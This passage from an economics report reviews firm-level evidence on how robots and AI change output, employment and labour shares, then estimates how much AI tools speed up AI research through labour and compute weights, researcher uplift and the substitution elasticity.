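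Robots did not cause all of this gap, because the adopters already differed from other firms before they had robots. Among firms in the same industry that had no robots when they joined the survey, a firm with twice the output of another was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt them later. Exporters were also more likely to adopt, and large exporters might well have outgrown their rivals without robots. Firms with many graduates were less likely to adopt than other firms of their size, probably because robots can't do much of the work graduates do.

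Koch and colleagues therefore compared each firm with its own past:

ln Y = γ₁R + γ₂R₋₄ + controls + ε

R is 1 if the firm uses robots this year and 0 if it doesn't, and R₋₄ is the same indicator four years earlier. The controls include firm fixed effects and a constant for each industry in each year, which removes industry-wide booms and slumps. They also include the firm's productivity, capital per worker, skills, research spending and exports four years earlier. For a firm that has had robots for at least four years, the effect on log output is γ₁ + γ₂. The equation doesn't include current capital and labour, so this effect includes the output of any machines and staff the firm added along with the robots.

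Another version of the analysis replaces the controls for past performance with weights. For example, a firm whose sales, growth and other records gave it a 20% chance of adopting robots would count 1/0.2 = 5 times if it adopted them and 1/0.8 = 1.25 times if it didn't. A large, fast-growing firm with an 80% chance would count 1.25 times if it adopted them and 5 times if it didn't. After reweighting, small, slow-growing firms make up the same share of adopters as of non-adopters, and so do large, fast-growing ones.

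As a check, Koch and colleagues added a variable for firms that would have robots four years later. Its effect should be positive if adopters were already pulling ahead. Without any correction for past performance, the estimate was 0.073 and statistically significant. After the reweighting, it was 0.075 but no longer significant, because its margin of error had grown. Koch and colleagues took the loss of significance as a sign that they had dealt with the problem reasonably well, but the nearly unchanged estimate means future adopters may still have been several per cent ahead before the robots arrived. Even so, the same equation shows their output rising by a further 21% afterwards.

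None of these corrections can account for something that managers know but the records don't contain. If a firm wins a large contract and buys robots to fulfil it, the contract may explain much of the rise in its output.

### More output, mostly from more inputs

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. They identified robot buyers from a government survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files. Only 598 firms bought robots, but they employed 20% of the workforce. The researchers compared five-year changes at robot buyers with those at other firms in the same narrow industry and local labour market, allowing for differences in size and in value added per worker in 2010. They did not correct for growth before 2010, and acknowledge that firms with better prospects may be more likely to buy robots.

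The table shows how adopters changed relative to other firms. The Spanish results are from the reweighted version, except for productivity, which has its own equation. (Both papers read changes in logarithms as percentages, so some of their figures are slightly lower.)

| | Spain | France | France, firms weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +27% | +23% | +10% |
| Employment | +13% | +12% | +6% |
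| Labour share | −5.2 points | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| Total factor productivity | +0.4% to +1.0% a year | +2.4% | −1.1% |

Output means the value of production in the Spanish data and value added in the French data, and each labour share is a share of that same measure. The Spanish changes took between four and seven years. The exact time is unknown because the survey didn't record the exact year of adoption.

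Adopters in both countries hired more people. In Spain they hired more low-skilled workers too, and mass redundancies were no more common at firms that adopted robots than at other firms. Average pay hardly changed in either country.

The last two columns use the same French firms. The first weights every firm equally, so the smaller adopters have a large influence. The second weights firms by employment, which halves most of the effects, and the change in productivity is no longer distinguishable from zero. The employment-weighted figures are the better guide to robots' effect on French manufacturing as a whole.

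Productivity rose much less than output in both countries. In the unweighted French results, value added per hour rose by about 10%, but total factor productivity rose by only 2.4%. Under standard growth accounting, extra capital accounts for the remaining three quarters of the rise in value added per hour.

For Spain, Koch and colleagues estimated productivity from a Cobb-Douglas function with value added as output. They allowed last year's robots to affect this year's productivity:

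ω = g(ω₋₁, R₋₁) + ξ

Here ω is productivity, g is a flexible function and ξ is news. The method assumes that firms can't install robots as soon as they receive good news. In the simplest version, robots raise productivity by 0.4% a year. In these data, productivity advantages fade very slowly, so the gain builds up to about 1.5% after four years and 3.7% after ten. Only exporters gained, by about 1.3% a year, perhaps because they can spread the cost of new methods over larger sales.

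A productivity gain of 1.5% accounts for only a small part of a 27% rise in output. If value added rose as much as production, and the labour weight was 0.65, the 13% rise in staff would account for about 8% more output. Capital would have to grow by around 50% to account for the rest, which is possible for a firm building a new production line. But this calculation assumes that adopters have the same exponents as other firms, and the fall in their labour share suggests that their exponents changed.

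A firm's labour share can also fall because its markup rises, if robots cut its costs and it doesn't pass the whole saving on to customers. Koch and colleagues compared robots with computer-controlled machine tools, computer-aided design and systems that link machines through a central computer, and found that only robots significantly reduced the labour share. If higher markups were the main reason, the other technologies that raised output should probably have reduced it too. So the fall more likely comes from robots taking over tasks, although this evidence is indirect.

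In a later paper on Spanish manufacturers, *Measuring the Technological Bias of Robot Adoption*, Koch and Manuylov (2022) distinguished between productivity that raises output from any mix of inputs and productivity that makes each hour of labour more effective. They found that robots affect both. A Cobb-Douglas function can't separate the two, because doubling the effectiveness of labour multiplies output by 2^β, just as multiplying A by 2^β would. If σ is below 1, making labour more effective also lowers labour's share of income, so robots can reduce the labour share this way too.

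### Gains at competitors' expense

Suppose two furniture makers each sell 100 tables a week. One installs robots, cuts its price and sells 120, while the other's sales drop to 85. The adopter now sells 41% more than its rival, so a study comparing the two would estimate that the robots raised output by 41%. But the adopter's output rose by only 20%, and the industry's by 2.5%. The study overstates both gains because the robots also reduced the rival's sales.

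Acemoglu and colleagues measured how robot purchases affect competing firms by first calculating how much each firm competes with robot buyers. For example, a firm that makes 70% of its sales in an industry where robot buyers have 40% of the market, and 30% in an industry where they have 10%, has an exposure of 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%. The researchers then compared firms with the same main industry but different exposure through their other products.

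With firms weighted by employment, a 10 percentage point increase in exposure to competitors' robots reduced a firm's employment by 2.5% and its value added by 2.1%, although the value-added estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Exposure had no effect on the firm's labour share. This fits the idea that robots lower the labour share by taking over tasks, since a competitor's robots don't change how a firm makes its own products.

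"Competing with Robots: Firm-Level Evidence from France" estimates the combined effect on an industry in which robot buyers have 20% of employment, about the average. The buyers' own hiring raises employment by 0.7%, but losses at their competitors reduce it by 3.9%, so the industry loses 3.2% of its jobs. Applying the same weights to value added gives a fall of about 1.7%, with a margin of error wide enough to allow a rise of around 3%. The industry's value added could fall without France becoming poorer. If robots make its products cheaper, customers gain something that the industry's accounts don't include, and may spend the savings on other industries' products.

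In Spain, Koch and colleagues estimate that firms without robots lose about 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rises from zero to half. Their output falls by 11% to 14%, and there is weak evidence that more of them close. These losses could still make an industry more productive by moving labour to firms that use it better, but the Spanish evidence for this is mixed. Productivity in the sample fell by 25% between 1994 and 2007, mostly because of firms without robots, but those firms then did better than the adopters until 2014.

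Another French study reached the opposite conclusion about industry employment. In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021) used manufacturing data for 1995 to 2017 and found that automation raised employment at plants, at firms and in whole industries. They handled selection better by using the fact that French firms buy equipment from particular foreign suppliers. When a supplier becomes more productive, its existing customers have a reason to automate that is unrelated to their own prospects.

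However, they measured automation by investment in industrial equipment in general, including many machines that help people work instead of replacing them. Both results may be right for the machines they cover. Foreign trade could also explain part of the difference, because a French industry can gain jobs if its automated firms win sales from foreign rivals. A study that compares French firms only with each other would miss this.

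Studies of whole industries and regions avoid some of these problems, because gains and losses within each one partly cancel. Koch and colleagues report that Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, attributed 15% of economy-wide productivity growth to robots, and found almost no effect on total employment. Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found that robots in Germany moved jobs from manufacturing to services without changing the total. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers in the United States reduced the employed share of a local population by about 0.2 percentage points.

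An industry's labour share can fall even when the average firm's rises. In French manufacturing, the industry's share fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, while the simple average across firms rose by 2.37 points. The average rose because labour shares increased at the many small firms without robots. Labour shares fell at the firms that bought robots, and these firms were large enough to bring the industry's share down. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the gap between the two changes to the size and expansion of robot buyers. Robot buyers started with about the same labour share as other firms, so the industry's decline doesn't come simply from high-profit firms growing larger.

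### American plants with different weights

None of the estimates so far measures how much automation changes the weights on labour and capital. *Automation, Labor Share, and Productivity* (Dinlersoz and Wolf, 2018) lets these weights vary from plant to plant. It uses a 1991 US Census Bureau survey of about 10,000 plants in five industries, including machinery and electronics. The plants reported how much they depended on 17 technologies, such as robots, computer-controlled machine tools and automated storage, and how much they had invested in them. The paper turns their answers into an index from 0 to 5.

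Production workers' pay equals 17% of sales at the least automated plants and 9% at the most automated ones. Other staff's pay is no lower as a share of sales at the most automated plants, and may be slightly higher. Production workers make up about 70% of staff at the least automated plants and nearly 50% at the most automated ones, where they also earn more. Plants that were more automated in 1991 had larger falls in production workers' share of sales over the next five to ten years. The survey measured automation only once, so it can't show what happened when a plant automated. Plants may also have automated because they already needed few production workers.

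Dinlersoz and Wolf fitted a production function in which materials, energy and non-production staff have fixed Cobb-Douglas exponents, while capital and production labour combine as

[α^(2/σ) × K^ρ + (1 − α)^(2/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is a CES function, except that each plant chooses its own α. If w is the production wage and r the rental price of capital, the cheapest choice is

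α ÷ (1 − α) = (w/r)^(1 − σ)

K/L = (w/r)^(2 − σ)

With this choice, α equals capital's share of the combined cost of capital and production labour, so a plant's weight can be calculated from its accounts. When wages rise, a plant with σ below 1 buys more machines per hour of work and also changes its methods to give machines a larger weight. If σ is 0.5 and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, such a plant raises its capital per hour of work by about 15%, compared with 5% for a plant with fixed weights and 10% for a Cobb-Douglas plant.

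Dinlersoz and Wolf estimate σ at between 0.38 and 0.71. These figures aren't comparable with Raval's range of 0.3 to 0.5, although Dinlersoz and Wolf describe their estimates as consistent with his and others for American plants. Raval's σ measures the full percentage change in capital per hour when relative wages rise by 1%. In Dinlersoz and Wolf's model, that change is 2 − σ, or between 1.3 and 1.6. Under Cobb-Douglas it would be 1, so their plants replace people with machines more readily than Cobb-Douglas implies, while Raval's do so less readily.

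The choice of production function also affects how productive automated plants appear. In the *Online Appendix* to the published version, a plant with 1% higher productivity has a 0.28% higher automation index when the labour and capital weights can vary between plants. With a Cobb-Douglas function and constant returns, the figure is 0.08%. Dinlersoz and Wolf conclude that Cobb-Douglas understates the productivity of automated plants.

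Most of this difference seems to come from returns to scale rather than the weights. The CES version has decreasing returns, so it predicts less output from a large plant's inputs and makes large plants look more productive than the Cobb-Douglas version does. Large plants are also more automated. When the *Online Appendix* holds employment and capital per production worker constant, the link between automation and the gap in measured productivity shrinks by almost 90%. Productivity comparisons between plants with different weights also depend on the unit used to measure capital, as do forecasts that raise α and leave A unchanged. The lower labour shares are therefore much stronger evidence of changed weights than the productivity figures.

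### Early estimates for AI

In 2023 Dirk Czarnitzki, Gastón Fernández and Christian Rammer published one of the first production-function estimates of AI's effect, using a survey of German firms. They found that firms using AI produced more from the same inputs, both when AI use was measured as a yes-or-no answer and when it was measured by intensity. They modelled AI as a change in productivity, so the results can't show whether it changed the exponents.

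Work on American manufacturers found the opposite at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 with records of tens of thousands of businesses over nearly a decade. Only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants reported any AI use in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A plant whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after allowing for size, other digital technology and many other differences. Better-run firms are usually quicker to adopt new technology, so selection should have made AI look better.

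To deal with selection directly, the study used an instrument, something that changes a plant's chance of adopting AI but affects its productivity in no other way. The instrument was whether a lack of AI expertise had held the plant back. With it, the estimated productivity loss from adoption was about 44%.

The method divides the difference in productivity between plants with and without enough expertise by the difference in their AI use. Suppose plants with enough expertise are 10 percentage points more likely to use AI and are 4% less productive. If AI is the only reason for the lower productivity, using it must reduce productivity by 40%. The division also magnifies errors. If those plants are 1% less productive for an unrelated reason, the estimate is wrong by 10 percentage points. McElheran and colleagues don't regard their 44% estimate as typical. They apply it to plants whose decision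 to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, not to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted it anyway. Even for those plants, 44% seems too large to take literally.

The evidence of disruption inside the plants is more convincing. Plants using AI built up larger stocks of half-finished goods, invested more in robots and cut staff in the short term. Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of that loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. This suggests that the dip in the J-curve is partly a real loss of output, not only unrecorded investment.

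Early adopters later grew faster. Greater AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth between 2017 and 2021, when employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker. These figures exclude plants that closed, including any that closed after adopting AI unsuccessfully. They also predate the widespread use of language models, so the effects of using AI to inspect parts or forecast demand in 2021 may be a poor guide to the effects of AI agents now.

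In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised output per worker at European firms by 4% without reducing employment. They matched a survey of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States with the firms' financial accounts. About 45% of large firms used AI, compared with 24% of small ones. The definition of AI use was broad and included the analysis of very large datasets. Medium-sized and large firms gained the most, and adopters paid higher wages.

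They matched each European firm with American firms of the same size and industry that were similar in innovation, investment, management and access to finance. They then used the share of those American firms that used AI as an instrument for the European firm's own decision. This removes one source of bias, because a European firm's recent success can't affect what American firms do. But the instrument also partly measures how innovative and well managed a firm is, and such firms are probably more productive even without AI. The 4% could therefore still include some of the benefit of good management.

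Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4% gain to capital deepening because employment didn't fall. This doesn't follow from employment alone, since higher productivity or a change in the exponents could also let the same staff produce 4% more. With a capital exponent of 0.35, capital per worker would have to be about 12% higher to explain the whole gain. If it rose by only 3%, three quarters of the gain would have to come from something else.

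A 4% gain is small compared with the gains in experiments with individual workers. In their review of this research, *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments at work. These results are compatible with a 4% gain for the whole firm, because if AI makes people 20% more productive at a fifth of a firm's work, the firm gains about 4%, provided that they use the time saved to produce more. In addition, more than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, while much of a firm's work is harder to specify.

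A firm's total employment can also hide changes in whom it hires. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, American companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while studies in Denmark found effects of less than 1%. If a production function measures labour only by the number of workers, any shift towards experienced staff will appear as higher productivity.

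We also can't apply the European 4% to a whole industry. If the adopters won some of their sales from firms without AI, as robot users did in France and Spain, the industry gained less than 4% per worker at the adopting firms. If they improved their methods without taking sales from others, the gain could spread as competitors copied them. McElheran and colleagues found signs that gains spread within firms. Plants without AI were far more productive if other plants in the same firm used it. Their estimate of 40% again comes from an instrument, so its size is doubtful.

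## Labour and computing power in AI research

AI companies improve their models by thinking of possible changes, writing code to try them and testing them in experiments on large numbers of chips. We can treat this as a single production process with two inputs, researchers' labour and computing power, usually called compute:

pace of research progress = constant × labour^β × compute^α

One measure of AI research output is how much better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. By 2026, they had reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Because this output isn't a sum of money, an accounting identity can't by itself create a good Cobb-Douglas fit.

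If AI makes researchers four times as productive and compute stays the same, research progress becomes 4^β times as fast, where β is the labour weight. The labour weight therefore determines how much AI tools can speed up AI research without more chips. Published values of β range from about 0.3 to 0.8.

### Where the weights come from

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Michael Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) set the highest labour weight, 0.80, because pay made up about 80% of value added in the American scientific research and development services industry in 2017. They set the compute exponent at 0.20. Computing capital has doubled roughly every two years, which makes it 32 times larger after a decade. With an exponent of 0.20, that growth alone would double output (32^0.20 = 2). The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents have also doubled about every ten years.

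This agreement holds only if the number of researchers did not grow. If their number had also doubled in a decade, the formula would predict 3.5 times as many papers. The 80% is also a poor guide to AI companies, since the industry covers many kinds of laboratory and value added excludes spending on rented equipment. Suppose an AI laboratory pays its staff £10 million, spends £2.5 million on its own equipment and rents £20 million of cloud computing. Staff then account for 80% of its value added but only 31% of its costs.

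AI companies' spending suggests a much lower labour weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the rest and companies minimise cost, the labour weight is about 0.33. Their spending shows what managers believe each input adds, though managers may misjudge what their companies need.

However, these shares are changing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If staff costs start at a third of the total and triple while compute costs quadruple, their share falls to 27% within a year. Fixed Cobb-Douglas weights can't explain such a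 fall unless the companies were spending in the wrong proportions at some point. (Anthropic's figures include the compute that serves customers, so its research compute may have grown more slowly.)

Some compute also runs AI agents that do work researchers used to do. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If an economist groups this compute with the compute that runs experiments, the labour weight will come out too low, because the agents' work will not be counted as labour.

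Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, uses weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. He chose these by judgement rather than estimating them from data, and considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The 0.55 applies to how fast people work. Doubling everyone's speed is worth more than doubling the number of staff, partly because a larger staff needs more coordination. Since companies can hire people but can't buy speed, their spending should imply a labour weight below 0.55 even if Greenblatt is right.

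The choice of weight makes a large difference to the result:

| Basis for the labour weight | Labour weight | Progress if researchers are 4 times as productive | Productivity gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll of research organisations | 0.80 | 3.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Greenblatt's high value | 0.70 | 2.6 times | 2.7 times |
| Greenblatt's central value | 0.55 | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
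| AI companies' spending | 0.33 | 1.6 times | 8 times |
| Greenblatt's low value | 0.30 | 1.5 times | 10 times |

AI models also improve because companies train them with more compute each year. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If researchers become four times as productive, algorithms improve 2.14 times as fast, and overall progress is 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. For overall progress to double in speed, researchers would have to become 5.3 times as productive.

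Anthropic apparently gives labour much less weight. When it released details of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI in a staff survey, but estimated that doubling overall progress would require a gain about ten times larger. In Greenblatt's formula, a required gain of 40 times implies a labour weight of only 0.25. Greenblatt doubts that the survey measured the right thing and guesses that the true gain was about 1.55 times.

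### Estimating researcher uplift from code

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective work. Greenblatt defines it as how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to be just as useful to the company. If they would have to do everything, including meetings, three times as fast, uplift is 3.

Uplift is usually smaller than the speedup on the tasks people now give AI. A researcher might use AI to make a project diagram in one hour instead of 25, a 25-fold speedup. But nobody would have spent 25 hours on the diagram, so it may be worth little more than an hour of the researcher's time.

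Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried in July 2026 to infer uplift from the amount of code Anthropic produces. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa represented a researcher's job with a Cobb-Douglas function of its own:

researcher's output = code^c × other work^(1 − c)

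Here c is the fraction of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI, and other work includes thinking, writing and planning experiments. If c is 0.5 and the amount of other work hasn't changed, uplift is

8^0.5 = 2.83

With Greenblatt's labour weight and no additional compute, research progress is then

2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast.

The value of 0.5 is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable. If coding took up only a third of researchers' time, the same increase in code would give an uplift of 2, and research would progress 1.46 times as fast.

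Code may also be a poor substitute for other work, while Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a CES function:

| σ between code and other work | Increase in code written per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
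| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because Anthropic's figure measures the amount of code, not the speed of writing it. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so they must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. That speed also frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same amount.

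These effects nearly cancel when the amount of code increases by a factor of about e², or 7.4. If we instead knew that the amount of code written per hour had increased eightfold, uplift would be 2.2 at a σ of 0.5 and 4.5 at a σ of 2.

### Verbose and low-value code

An eightfold increase in lines of code may overstate the increase in useful code. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers who did some tasks with AI and others without it added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a rough central estimate of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers uplift to 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the figures by much more than a factor of 2. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times its old level, and it then more than tripled in two quarters.

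AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa considered a case where the speedup on important code is the cube root of the speedup on unimportant code. This reduces uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how researchers previously divided their coding time. Also correcting for verbosity reduces it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

Researchers may also write code of little value because it has become easy and fun. That would break the assumption in all these calculations that people divide their time in whatever way advances research most. Developers can misjudge AI's benefits. In the 2025 trial, they thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

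Newer AI tools seem to help more. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the original trial, with a margin of error from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The true gain may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to drop out of the trial.

Human attention may limit the value of the additional code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that in August 2026, AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

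On the other hand, Kwa's main calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. After weighing the problems, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, which would make research progress 1.66 times as fast. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

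METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) started instead from the output of research, estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

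The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

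A company's models can improve faster even if its researchers aren't more productive. When Anthropic's scores jumped in spring 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company might have caught up with its rivals or trained an unusually large model. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

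The 80% is a judgement that outsiders can't fully check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Credit for added compute

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for experiments.

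Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If an extra unit of compute always costs the same and progress is as valuable as before, research compute should grow by the same factor as the speed of progress, which is also the uplift factor. With an uplift of 2, the company doubles its research compute and progress becomes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. On a log scale, AI contributes 55% of that gain and compute 45%.

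Applying these proportions to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI assigns 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to added compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the same split.

The assumption about cost may well be wrong. More compute for experiments has to come from new chips or from the chips that train models and serve customers, so each additional unit may cost more than the last. With Greenblatt's weights, the split then changes as follows:

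| Change in the cost of an extra unit when research compute doubles | Due to AI | Due to added compute | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 1.5 times as high | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| 2.5 times as high | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Too high to add any compute | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Barlark reports that AI's share of the combined effect of AI and compute reaches 80% if the cost rises 2.5-fold with each doubling. On these weights, that is 64% of the whole acceleration. Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute to its researchers, but this would give AI an 80% share only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

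The labour weight matters as much as the cost of compute. With a labour weight of 0.33, as implied by AI companies' spending, and constant costs, only 26% of the credit would go to AI and 54% to compute.

The estimates of uplift fit Tadepalli's account somewhat better than one without added research compute. If overall progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made progress 1.8 times as fast. Since a third of progress comes from larger training runs, research must have become 2.2 times as fast. That requires an uplift of 4.2 without added research compute, but only 2.2 if compute grew in proportion. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is closer to the second figure. However, if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's comparison across all developers, an uplift of 2.0 would be enough without added research compute.

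A stronger objection to Tadepalli's split is that compute was already growing rapidly before the acceleration. If Anthropic's research compute had grown fourfold every year since 2023, that growth would also have supported the earlier pace of progress. Compute growth can help explain the acceleration only if it rose above its earlier trend. Compute allocation is one of the three things Anthropic proposes to report in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and regular figures would make it easier to check whether compute growth rose in this way.

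Even if the 36% is correct, it doesn't necessarily contradict METR. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is the underlying cause of both parts, just as better software can lead a warehouse to invest in machines. Without AI tools, the company would then have lost the whole 80%. If a regulator had frozen its research compute instead, it would have lost roughly the 36%. Tadepalli, who is mainly interested in regulation, concludes that the result favours limits on research compute.

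### Whether researchers can replace compute

Both Kwa's 1.77 and Tadepalli's 44% assume that σ is 1 between researchers' labour and compute. Kwa's checks don't test this, because they vary only how well code substitutes for a researcher's other work. With Greenblatt's weights as the starting point and no additional compute, progress depends on σ as follows:

| Researcher uplift | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
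|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 times | 3.5 times | 5.1 times |
| 100 | 1 | 2.2 times | 13 times | 41 times |

σ makes a moderate difference at the level of uplift that Kwa estimates, unless σ is close to zero. It matters far more than the weights if AI does nearly all the work of researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared compute per employee with the wage divided by the price of compute. Their estimate of 2.58 means that researchers can readily make up for a lack of compute, perhaps by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully.

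They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In this version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional labour is useless without more experiments.

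The two estimates conflict because they measure the price of compute differently. Suppose a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models need a hundred times more compute. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages. Meanwhile, companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the price is measured per unit, companies are spending more on an input that has become cheaper, which suggests that compute is a good substitute for labour. Measured per experiment, the price has risen, so the same growth in spending suggests that labour can't replace compute.

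The data can't show which version is right, and they are especially weak for experiments. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

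The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 and would make labour and compute weak complements rather than substitutes. Simultaneity is another problem, because a discovery that makes researchers more valuable may raise both their wages and the amount of compute they can use.

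Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI that could do all of a researcher's work would set off explosive progress if the amount of compute stayed fixed. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. Let φ be the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when algorithms are 1% better, and λ the percentage by which it rises with 1% more research effort. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, φ plus λ times the labour weight must be above 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone must be above 1, because compute limits what additional researchers can achieve.

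For example, if φ is 0.3, λ is 0.8 and the labour weight is 0.55, the relevant total is 1.1 when σ is above 1, 0.74 when σ is 1 and 0.3 when σ is below 1. Progress would explode only when σ is above 1.

An experiment would provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how fast they would progress, relative to now, with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Under Greenblatt's weights, the answers should be about 1.46, 1.37 and 2 times as fast. If σ were near zero, doubling either input alone would barely speed up progress.

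### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues tried to avoid these uncertainties by directly estimating how much research productivity rises as models improve. They roughly calculated that progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9%.

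A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 9% more productive, this raises research productivity by about 0.6%, which eventually improves algorithms by another 0.6%. Each round of improvement is then smaller than the one before. The threshold is about 15% per point, at which each round would be about as large as the last.

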